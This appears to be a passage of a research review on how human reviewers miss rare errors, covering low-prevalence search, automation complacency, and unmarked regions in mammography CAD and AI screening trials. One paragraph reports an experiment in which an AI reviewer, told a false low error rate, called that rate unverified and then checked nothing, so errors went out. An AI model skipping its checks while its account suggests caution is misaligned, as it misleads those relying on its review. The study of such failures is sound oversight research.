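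The rarity of each kind of target also matters. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of the game Airport Scanner found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the rare ones may have been harder to recognise. If the same holds for documents, a reviewer who often finds typos could still overlook a very rare kind of error, such as an invented quotation.

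### Test mammograms in routine screening

Volunteers in a laboratory have little at stake, but Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months, they mixed 100 test mammograms, half showing cancer and half normal, into the screening workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 test cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases showed cancer.

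| Setting | Cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Normal cases called abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | about 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists could recognise most of the cancers they missed in routine screening. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15 cancers, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think a real patient is involved. That seems right, but the laboratory readers knew they were in a study, which may have made them more watchful. The researchers couldn't avoid this problem, because radiologists would notice if half of their screening patients had cancer.

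By a rough calculation, the criterion (c) rose from about −0.3 in the laboratory to about 0.2 in the clinic, so the radiologists demanded more evidence. Sensitivity (d') also seems to have fallen, from about 1.8 to 1.4. But these figures combine different readers, and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. In an earlier laboratory study, Gur and colleagues found no effect of prevalence on how well radiologists told diseased from healthy cases, but their later reanalysis of the radiologists' confidence ratings suggested that the criterion had shifted.

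### Demanding more evidence and stopping sooner

When targets are rare, people may need more evidence before they report one (a stricter criterion), and they may also stop searching sooner. The evidence for a stricter criterion is very strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could be chance. The shift in criterion did not differ reliably between professionals and novices.

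The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results. The researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. The shift was also almost one standard deviation larger in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right, and most people who check documents get no such feedback.

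Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories. When one category became rarer, people began to include doubtful cases in it. A reviewer of very clean drafts might similarly start to call harmless wording an error. However, this reversal has not appeared reliably in visual search.

Adding more reviewers may not help if all of them become stricter. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment with people who label examples for AI systems. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced mistakes. But in one version of the task, individuals missed more than half of the rare cases, and combining their judgements increased the misses because the majority was usually wrong about them.

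The evidence for early stopping is more mixed. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites research in which observers never looked at many of the rare targets they missed. Fleck and Mitroff also found that people answered about a quarter of a second faster leading up to a miss than leading up to a successful detection. Both results fit the idea that people stop too soon. Early stopping can also look like a stricter criterion, because someone who looks at less of a display has fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

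But making people slow down does not cure the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of common targets, with feedback, improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Wolfe and Van Wert then tested the reverse situation, with a target in 98% of simulated bags. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, people raised more false alarms, which means their criterion had shifted, but they did not give the very common answer "present" any faster.

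*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that, in dynamic search, people miss rare targets because these have to stand out more before they get any attention, not because people stop searching early. That would explain why people fail to look at rare targets even when they keep searching.

Fleck and Mitroff challenged both explanations. They gave ten other people the same task but added a key that reversed the previous answer. These people missed 27% of the rarest tools before corrections and 10% after. The remaining effect of prevalence was not significant. Many had evidently noticed the tool just after they pressed "absent". The researchers concluded that rarity may not be a general cause of high miss rates.

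Such slips of the hand probably matter much less in document review. Fleck and Mitroff's participants made 1,400 decisions in about 80 minutes, usually in under three seconds each. The researchers doubted that such slips explain misses in radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. The later mammogram study found that rarity had a large effect in that slower work, so rarity seems to cause misses in other ways too.

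A newer explanation is mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, some of these misses are not strictly caused by expectations, because the searcher was thinking about something else rather than judging an error unlikely.

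### The best criterion when errors are rare

A stricter criterion can be the right response to rare errors. When almost everything is sound, a suspicious-looking item is more likely to be a false alarm. A reviewer who wants to keep total costs as low as possible should report an error when the expected cost of silence is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, that means reporting an error when:

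P(evidence | faulty) / P(evidence | sound) > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of false alarm / cost of miss]

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the item is faulty than if it is sound. On the right, p is the share of items that are faulty.

For example, suppose a reviewer gives each item a suspicion score. Sound items score 0 on average and faulty items score 2, and both sets of scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer's sensitivity (d') is therefore 2. With these curves, the best cut-off score is 1 + ln(t)/2, where t is the right side of the rule. If misses and false alarms cost the same, the results are:

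- When 20% of items are faulty, t is 0.80/0.20 = 4 and the cut-off is 1.69. The reviewer misses about 38% of the faulty items, so 7.6% of all items pass with an error.
- When 2% of items are faulty, t is 0.98/0.02 = 49 and the cut-off is 2.95. The reviewer misses about 83% of the faulty items, but only 1.7% of all items pass with an error.

A better source can therefore raise the share of errors that people miss and still reduce the number they miss. Real searches show the same pattern. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment without corrections, the miss rate tripled as tools became rarer, but the number of missed tools fell from about 50 per 1,000 displays when half of the displays had a tool to about six when one in 50 did.

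A large enough improvement in the source guarantees that fewer errors get through. In the worked example, 7.6% of items from the rougher source pass with an error. Only 2% of items from the cleaner source contain errors, so fewer would get through even if nobody checked them. A smaller improvement can let more errors through. If the share of faulty items falls from 50% to 35%, the share that pass with an error rises slightly in the same calculation, from 7.9% to 8.6%.

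Real reviewers don't follow the rule exactly. If radiologists followed it with the sensitivity they showed in the laboratory, and considered a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up equally bad, they would miss about 95% of cancers when 1% of cases have one. They missed 30%, presumably because they consider a missed cancer much worse.

The example also assumes that the reviewer examines every item equally carefully. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who recognises any error they come across but has to decide how long to look. Suppose that it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 minutes to fix it and 600 minutes to deal with it later if it escapes. In this model, a reviewer who knows the AI's error rate and chooses the best checking time lets through errors in a constant share of drafts:

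share of drafts with an escaped error = 5 / (600 − 10) = about 0.85%

The share of drafts that still contain an error after review is the same whether the AI makes an error in 30% of drafts or in 2%, because the reviewer spends less time checking as the AI improves. Between those two error rates, the share of errors the reviewer misses rises from about 3% to 42%. Fewer errors escape only when the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worth the reviewer's time. If the reviewer stops at the first error found, the share of drafts with an escaped error rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% to 0.84%.

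### When the rare errors cost more

If rare errors do more damage, the reviewer should require less evidence before reporting one. The table applies the worked example to 1,000 items:

| Faulty items | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Share of faulty items missed | Errors that escape | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | same | 38% | 76 | 36 |
| 20 | same | 83% | 17 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 times | 42% | 8 | 36 |
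| 20 | 49 times | 16% | 3 | 155 |

In the last row, the heavy penalty for a miss exactly offsets the rarity of errors. The reviewer catches most errors, but only about one in ten of the reviewer's reports is correct. Automated checkers have the same difficulty. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates tools that look for invented citations. If 2% of citations are invented, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent tool are correct. The tools that flag most readily catch at least 87% of the invented citations, but fewer than one in 35 of their flags is correct.

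Reviewers may not know that the errors remaining in the cleaner source are more serious. If they keep the criterion for equal costs, they miss 17 errors from the cleaner source and 76 from the rougher one. Despite having fewer missed errors, the cleaner source does more harm overall if each one is more than about four and a half times as harmful as one from the rougher source.

Even when people know what is at stake, they may not adjust their searches enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, higher rewards for rare targets improved detection, but how often a target appeared affected people's searches more than its reward did. People also respond to the effort of reporting an error. In an experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (2026), people checked figures that an AI had extracted from tables. When they had to type the correct value after flagging an error, they made fewer corrections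 and accepted more wrong figures.

### Checking a machine that is usually right

People who supervise reliable machines face a similar problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of complacency, in which people monitor a machine too little because it usually works. People tend to monitor more reliable machines less carefully. Both experts and novices are prone to complacency, and simple practice does not remove it. It occurs mainly when other tasks compete for attention, so an editor who is only checking a draft may be less vulnerable than one who is also writing another.

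Better AI can make the final result worse if people relax too much. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. Recruiters with better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with worse AI. They spent less time on each one and were more likely to choose the recommended candidate automatically. These effects came from the more experienced recruiters. Recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved.

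This is important evidence against assuming that better AI always leaves fewer mistakes, but assessing an applicant involves broader judgement than finding an error in a document. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (2026) presents a simulation with the opposite result. As the AI's accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, predicted error rates fell from 21–41% to 5–9%, and clinicians' reliance on the AI rose by only about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation assumes that reliance responds weakly to accuracy, but the response was apparently much stronger among Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

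Reviewers may also have less reason to check an AI that is rarely wrong. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's argument that paying people to stay vigilant becomes more expensive as AI improves. Suppose a thorough check takes effort worth $2 to the worker and catches every error. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a bonus for a correct result has to be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. At 1%, it has to be at least $200.

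Recent experiments that vary how often AI is wrong rarely measure whether people catch its errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested 577 people with AI error rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, but measured how much they would bid to use the AI rather than how many of its errors they found. In *Bias in the Loop*, the AI's first three tables were either all correct or all wrong, but the strongest predictor of how well people checked was their existing attitude to AI.

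Lijo came closer to a direct test, but the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It reviewed short briefs with nine financial figures each. Its instructions counted each check as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 600, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When Lijo gave the model the true error rate, it checked no figures in three-quarters of the briefs if the rate was 2%, and checked all of them if the rate was 10% or more.

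Lijo then gave the reviewer briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When the reviewer knew the true rate, it missed no errors. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. It corrected every error its checks exposed, so every miss came from not checking. The experiment doesn't directly show how people behave, but it separates the reviewer's belief about the error rate from the real rate. Lijo also told the reviewer to treat the 3% rate as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews it described the rate that way and then checked nothing.

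## What reviewers miss when a computer aid marks nothing

Many computer aids, such as spelling checkers, mark only the places where they detect a possible fault. Where the aid marks nothing, a reviewer may assume there is nothing to find. If there is a fault there, the missing mark is called a false-negative prompt. Most research on these prompts comes from breast screening, where biopsies and later examinations establish which women had cancer.

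Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses a mammogram and marks areas that may be cancerous. The marks, or prompts, are meant only to attract attention. The reader, usually a radiologist, decides whether a marked area looks suspicious and whether to recall the woman for more tests. US regulators first approved CAD in 1998, and by 2016 more than 92% of US facilities with digital mammography used it, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*.

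The Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to read the images before they see the software's marks, and forbids them to disregard a finding because the software didn't mark it (*Modern Breast Cancer Detection*). If readers always followed these rules, CAD could help them find more cancers but could never lead them to dismiss one they had already found.

Earlier experiments gave some reason to doubt that people would keep to them. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, either by following its errors or by failing to act when it flags nothing. In experiments by Skitka and colleagues, students monitored simulated aircraft instruments with an automated aid. They knew that the aid could fail and that the other instruments never did, yet many followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues point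 out in *Computer Aided Detection* that mammogram readers don't even have a second, perfectly reliable instrument to consult.

### Cancers the software had not marked

A British trial had 50 readers examine 180 mammograms with and without CAD, and found no average effect on how many cancers they recalled. But the software missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers in the trial, too few to study what happens when it fails. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, half of them cancers, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The software had marked the right place in 10 of the cancers, only wrong places in 11, and nothing in the other 9.

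Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial examined the new set with the software's output. They recalled only 52% of the cancers, compared with an average of 76% with CAD in the trial. The new cancers might simply have been harder, so the researchers had 19 other readers examine the same cases without the output:

| Cases | Number | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
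| Cancer, marked in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with marks | 12 | 8% | 13% |
| Normal, no marks | 18 | 6% | 12% |

The cancers were hard to detect, since even the readers without CAD recalled fewer than usual. Six senior readers then looked at them again, knowing where each cancer was. From their answers, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers probably could not be seen on a mammogram. With those six cancers excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it. That difference was still highly significant, but it is based on only five cancers.

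The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The group with CAD included more radiologists (12 of 20, against 6 of 19). It also recalled 9 percentage points fewer of the correctly marked cancers, although that gap could be due to chance. If the gap arose because one group was generally more cautious than the other, the missing marks would account for only about 12 of the 21 points.

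Readers with CAD also recalled fewer normal cases, which suggests that they were more reluctant to recall anyone whose images had no marks. A rough calculation from the detectable unmarked cancers and the unmarked normal cases gives a criterion (c) of about 1.0 with CAD and 0.5 without. Sensitivity (d') differs less, at about 1.1 with CAD and 1.3 without. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from readers requiring stronger evidence before recalling a patient, rather than from being less able to tell cancer from normal tissue.

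Readers may examine an unmarked image less thoroughly. They may also notice something ambiguous, see that the software has not marked it and decide that it is harmless. In their later chapter, Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader who expects marks may let a borderline area pass at first, counting on a mark to prompt a second look. If no mark appears, the woman is not recalled. The reader has technically obeyed the rules, because they never changed a decision on account of a missing mark.

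It is reasonable to be reassured by the absence of marks. In the original trial, about a third of the cases were cancers. Each set of 60 had one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked normal cases, so an unmarked case had only an 8–25% chance of being cancer. In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers. The readers had learned from a version of the task in which the aid was more sensitive, and the researchers deliberately did not tell them that anything had changed.

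Some readers evidently did not notice the change. Only ten returned the questionnaire afterwards, but four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

Two other teams found similar effects with designs that avoid unequal groups. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, which Alberdi and colleagues summarise, seven radiologists read mammograms in five conditions, one with no prompts and four with prompts of varying accuracy. The radiologists missed more cancers in unprompted areas when the prompts were less accurate. Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, once with CAD and once without. With CAD, the radiologists recalled more of the visible cancers it marked and fewer of the visible cancers it left unmarked.

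### Gains and losses within the same mammogram

In the British trial, too, each reader saw every case both with and without CAD, in random order and at least a week apart. The trial found no average effect, possibly because readers had ignored the marks. To find out, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, checked the paper reports, on which readers had drawn every area that caught their attention and rated how suspicious it looked. They focused on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. These contained 82 cancerous areas, of which the software had correctly marked 48.

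| Cancerous areas | Change in share readers noted, with CAD | Change in share readers judged suspicious, with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked by the software | +1.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Not correctly marked | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |
| All | −1.0 point (not significant) | −0.4 points (not significant) |

The software helped readers with the areas it marked and hurt them on the others, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The losses on unmarked areas are much smaller than in the 2004 experiment, which used cancers that were unusually hard to detect and included many more software failures. But they are better evidence that the software caused the losses, because each reader is compared with themselves.

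It is unclear whether readers overlooked the unmarked areas or dismissed them. They noted fewer areas at any level of suspicion, which could suggest that they didn't see the unmarked ones. But they might also have left out areas that they saw and judged harmless.

False marks had a larger effect than true ones. When the software marked a harmless area, the share of readers who noted it rose by 12.3 percentage points and the share who judged it suspicious rose by 4.9 points. When it marked a cancerous area, both shares rose by 2.8 points. So the marks affected both whether readers looked at an area and how they interpreted it, although the manufacturer intended them only to attract attention.

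The reports also showed that a recall doesn't always mean the reader found the cancer. In about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer, the reader had picked out the wrong area. This was equally common with and without CAD. It may explain why, in the 2004 experiment, four of the readers without CAD recalled one cancer and six recalled another, although the senior readers later judged both practically invisible. Something else in those images may have looked suspicious.

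### Which readers lost most

One would expect the best readers to be the least dependent on software. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, tested this with the same trial data. They measured each reader's skill without CAD as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of normal cases recalled:

discriminating ability = H − FA

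A reader who recalled people at random would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers also rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They fitted statistical models to estimate how CAD changed a reader's chance of recalling a cancer, given the reader's skill and the cancer's difficulty.

With CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled slightly more of the 45 easier cancers, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. The six most discriminating readers recalled fewer of the 15 difficult cancers, a drop of 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). They had recalled 40% of these without CAD, so CAD seems to have made them miss more than a third of the difficult cancers they would otherwise have recalled.

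This estimate calls for caution because it rests on only about 90 decisions, from six readers and 15 cancers, and the loss comes to about 13 of them. The researchers also chose the boundaries between groups after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate differences. They identified the best readers by their scores without CAD, but some of the six had probably been lucky in those sessions and would have done a little worse the second time anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this did not affect the results much, because readers' overall ability was only weakly related to how many cancers they recalled.

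The 2008 analysis offers a partial check because it measured skill over both sessions. It also estimated that the most effective 10–20% of readers did worse with CAD. But they did worse on moderately difficult areas that the software had marked correctly, so missing marks cannot be the cause. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that skilled readers may have seen so many false marks that they came to treat a mark on a doubtful area as a sign that it was harmless. In the 2013 study, the loss was not significant when the researchers analysed cancers with correct and incorrect prompts separately. The data therefore indicate that some very good readers did worse with the software, but not that missing marks were the only reason.

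The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones, where readers needed the most help. Because people and software tend to miss the same cancers, simply comparing marked and unmarked cancers can be very misleading. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers recalled 82% of the cancers that the software had marked in the right place and 15% of the others. The study had no unaided readings, so we can't tell how much of this gap was due to the missing marks. Most of the unmarked cancers may have been hard to see anyway.

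### Readers also ignore correct marks

Readers ignore many of the software's correct marks, which they would rarely do if they simply trusted it too much. In *Clinically missed cancer* (2012), Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues had eight radiologists read 300 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). In 66 of the mammograms, radiologists had missed a cancer during normal screening. On average, the eight ignored 71% of the correct marks.

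CAD still helped the radiologists somewhat. They found 64% of the cancers with it and 58% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty dismissing breast CAD*. But with CAD they also recalled more of the 234 healthy women, 85 instead of 76. The less experienced radiologists ignored fewer of the correct prompts and got more help from the software, according to Health Imaging's *AJR*.

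The cancers in this study had already been missed, so a mark on one may often have pointed to something that did not look like cancer even on a second look. Ignored marks seem less common with ordinary cancers. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* reports that in CADET II, a British trial, a reader using CAD recalled 160 of 201 cancers and passed over 16 that the software had correctly marked. A review of those 16 cases found no obvious pattern in the size or number of the marks.

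With older CAD, readers ignored marks and trusted their absence for the same reason. The software put about two false marks on each mammogram, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer. In one study that *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. An image without marks was unusual and therefore more informative. A reader who learns this from experience will discount the marks and be reassured when there are none. Cancers are also so rare in screening that Nishikawa and colleagues estimate a radiologist might read several thousand mammograms before finding CAD useful.

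When marks do influence readers, they may lead them to recall more people without making them better at telling who has cancer. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that screening had missed. With CAD, they identified 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women instead of 16.9%. These rates give a d', a measure of how well readers distinguish cancers from healthy cases, of about 0.5 in both conditions, so the radiologists could have found roughly as many extra cancers without CAD by recalling more people.

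*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* summarises the experience with the older software in routine use as more recalls, more biopsies and longer reading times, with no improvement in cancer detection.

### When AI gives a rating

Newer systems use deep learning, which learns from many example images instead of following rules that programmers wrote. Many rate the whole examination as well as marking areas. The rating can explicitly label an examination as clear, but it can also miss an abnormality or indicate one that isn't there.

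In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had written the suggestions. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Gave correct rating when suggestion was right | Gave correct rating when suggestion was wrong |
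|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Because the AI was fictitious, the result does not depend on the quality of 2023 software. Experience helped radiologists resist a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when given one. Some of the wrong suggestions rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was, so the table combines false alarms with misses.

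This seems to conflict with Povyakalo and colleagues' finding that the best readers lost the most. Both results can be true, because a skilled reader may resist bad advice better and still have more to lose from it. A reader who would have missed a difficult cancer anyway cannot be misled into missing it. Experience is also not the same as skill, and Dratsch's group of very experienced radiologists was small.

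By contrast, radiologists in a large chest X-ray experiment gave an AI system's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised in August 2026), varied whether professional radiologists saw the predictions and the patient's clinical history. They then compared the radiologists' answers with the conclusions they would have reached by combining all the evidence correctly. In the 2023 version, access to the clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but access to the predictions did not uniformly improve them.

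The same experiment found another mistake, which may be more relevant when an aid marks nothing. Radiologists did not account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If an image is hard for both the radiologist and the AI to interpret, the absence of a mark adds little to what the radiologist already knows.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, puts the chance of cancer at 10%, and would recall the woman at anything above 5%. The AI marks nothing. It is known to stay silent on 30% of cancers and on 90% of harmless shadows. The odds of cancer were 1 to 9, or 0.111, and the radiologist updates them as follows:

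0.111 × (0.30 / 0.90) = 0.037, or a chance of about 3.6%

The radiologist does not recall the woman. But suppose that the AI stays silent on 70% of the cancers that look this faint, because they are hard for software too. The correct calculation is then:

0.111 × (0.70 / 0.90) = 0.086, or a chance of about 8%

The radiologist should have recalled the patient. The average miss rate of 30% was accurate but did not apply to the cases where the radiologist needed help. A person can therefore give an AI too little weight overall and still be too reassured by it on the hardest cases.

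Modern systems still miss many cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from the British screening service. Of the cancers diagnosed over 39 months of follow-up, the system had identified 54.1% and the first human reader 43.7%. Some of the remaining cancers had probably not been visible at screening, but a clear result from the system still does not rule out cancer.

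Developers are trying to make unmarked images easier to interpret. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a system that indicates how reliable its own reading of a mammogram is. This could help a radiologist tell an image the AI classifies as clearly normal from one it cannot classify reliably.

### How a screening programme can still improve

The largest recent studies of AI in breast screening have favourable results. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

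The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They include those that radiologists missed as well as those that grew too late for anyone to see. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

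| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and a 44% reduction in the work of reading mammograms. The headline claim of 12% fewer interval cancers is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more, and it did. Screening with AI also found a larger share of cancers, and that difference was statistically significant.

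If low AI scores led radiologists to miss cancers, most of the missed cancers that caused symptoms within two years would be among the 82. The trial therefore puts an upper limit on how much harm of this kind there could have been. We can't tell from the trial whether there was any, because it compared two whole ways of working, not the effect of low scores alone.

The German PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram and could choose whether to use an AI viewer, which tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert in the viewer prompted the radiologist to look again.

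After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The software also rated the examinations in the control group but did not display the results, so it is possible to compare what radiologists found among the examinations it considered normal:

| Examinations the AI considered normal | Tag visible to at least one radiologist | Tag hidden |
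|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalled | 1,905 (12.3 per 1,000) | 1,162 (10.8 per 1,000) |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

If the radiologists with AI had found cancers at the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 among the examinations tagged "normal" instead of 20. That fits the idea that a "normal" tag makes radiologists miss cancers. They also spent a median of 16 seconds reading each tagged examination, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert.

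But the evidence is weak. There were so few cancers that the difference is statistically borderline. Radiologists chose when to use the viewer, and they used it more often for examinations that the AI tagged as normal, so the two groups of women may have differed. Radiologists with AI also recalled slightly more of the women with a normal tag than radiologists without it did, which is hard to explain if the tag had made them complacent.

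Even if all 16 missing cancers were due to the tag, the programme would have gained far more than it lost. Radiologists found 204 cancers after they accepted a safety-net alert on an examination they had first considered unsuspicious. The second radiologist might have caught some of these anyway, so the alerts added at most 204.

The same balance can be written as a formula. Let q be the share of faults that the aid marks, g the gain in detection on marked faults, and l the loss on unmarked ones:

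overall change = q × g − (1 − q) × l

In Alberdi and colleagues' 2008 analysis, the older software had correctly marked 48 of 82 cancerous areas, or 58.5%. With the software, readers identified 2.0 percentage points more of the marked areas and 3.7 points fewer of the unmarked ones. The overall change was therefore −0.4 points, which matches the reported result. The software would have had to mark about 65% of the areas to break even. If it had marked 90% with the same gain and loss, readers would have identified 1.4 points more of the cancerous areas overall, but still 3.7 points fewer of those it left unmarked.

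However, people tend to monitor more reliable machines less carefully, so l may rise along with q as an aid improves. The formula also counts every cancer equally. A programme could find more cancers and still do harm if the extra ones were slow-growing and it missed aggressive ones it would otherwise have found. In MASAI, the interval cancers after AI screening were if anything less aggressive than those after standard screening. Eisemann and colleagues left interval cancers to follow-up studies, as CancerNetwork's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Leads to Increased Breast Cancer Detection Rate* notes.

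### Spelling checkers and automated code review

Spelling checkers, like CAD, can leave errors unmarked. In *Does Spell-Checking Software Need a Warning Label?*, Galletta and colleagues (2005) studied people who checked text with spelling and grammar software. According to the chapter by Alberdi and colleagues, more skilled and experienced people were more likely than less skilled people to be harmed by the errors the software failed to mark.

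This resembles the result for the six most discriminating mammogram readers, and may have the same explanation. Someone with poor grammar would miss many unmarked errors with or without the software. A skilled writer would normally catch them, but loses that advantage by relying on the underlines. The software also misses some of the same errors people do, since both are more likely to miss a real word in the wrong place than a misspelling.

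In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 professional developers to review programs with or without a review that a large language model had written, and recorded more than 50 hours of their work. Developers who had the model's review agreed with most of the issues it raised. They tended to concentrate on the code it had commented on instead of searching the rest for other problems.

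Developers who started from the automated review reported more minor issues but no more serious ones. They saved no time and were no more confident in their reviews. They also shifted where they looked, as one would expect if uncommented code seemed to have been checked. It is harder to tell whether this made them miss serious faults. The total could be unchanged because they found some faults through the comments and missed others elsewhere, as in the British mammography trial, or because the automated review did not make them miss any. To find out, researchers would have to count the faults the model flagged separately from those it did not, as Alberdi and colleagues did with marked and unmarked cancers.

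Code review also differs from screening in ways that could make missing comments more or less harmful. A written comment gives a reason, so a developer can judge it more easily than a radiologist can judge a bare mark. But a detailed review of several issues may give the impression that the reviewer read all the code, while a few marks on an X-ray don't give a similar impression.

For AI drafts, the overlap between the errors the aid misses and those the reviewer misses may matter most. A spelling checker marks little in fluent text, even when the text is false. An AI system that checks the draft may share blind spots with the system that wrote it. If so, the absence of marks would be least informative about the errors the draft is most likely to contain. This extrapolates from mammography, where the software missed 11 of the 15 cancers that people found hardest to detect.

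## Whether a polished draft lowers error detection

Surface polish means correct grammar, clean formatting and fluent wording, whether or not the content is right. It may reassure readers, and AI tools can now add it to rough notes in seconds. If polish alone makes readers miss errors, a mistake in someone's notes becomes harder to catch after an AI tool tidies them, even if the tool adds no mistakes of its own.

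### Why polish might hide errors

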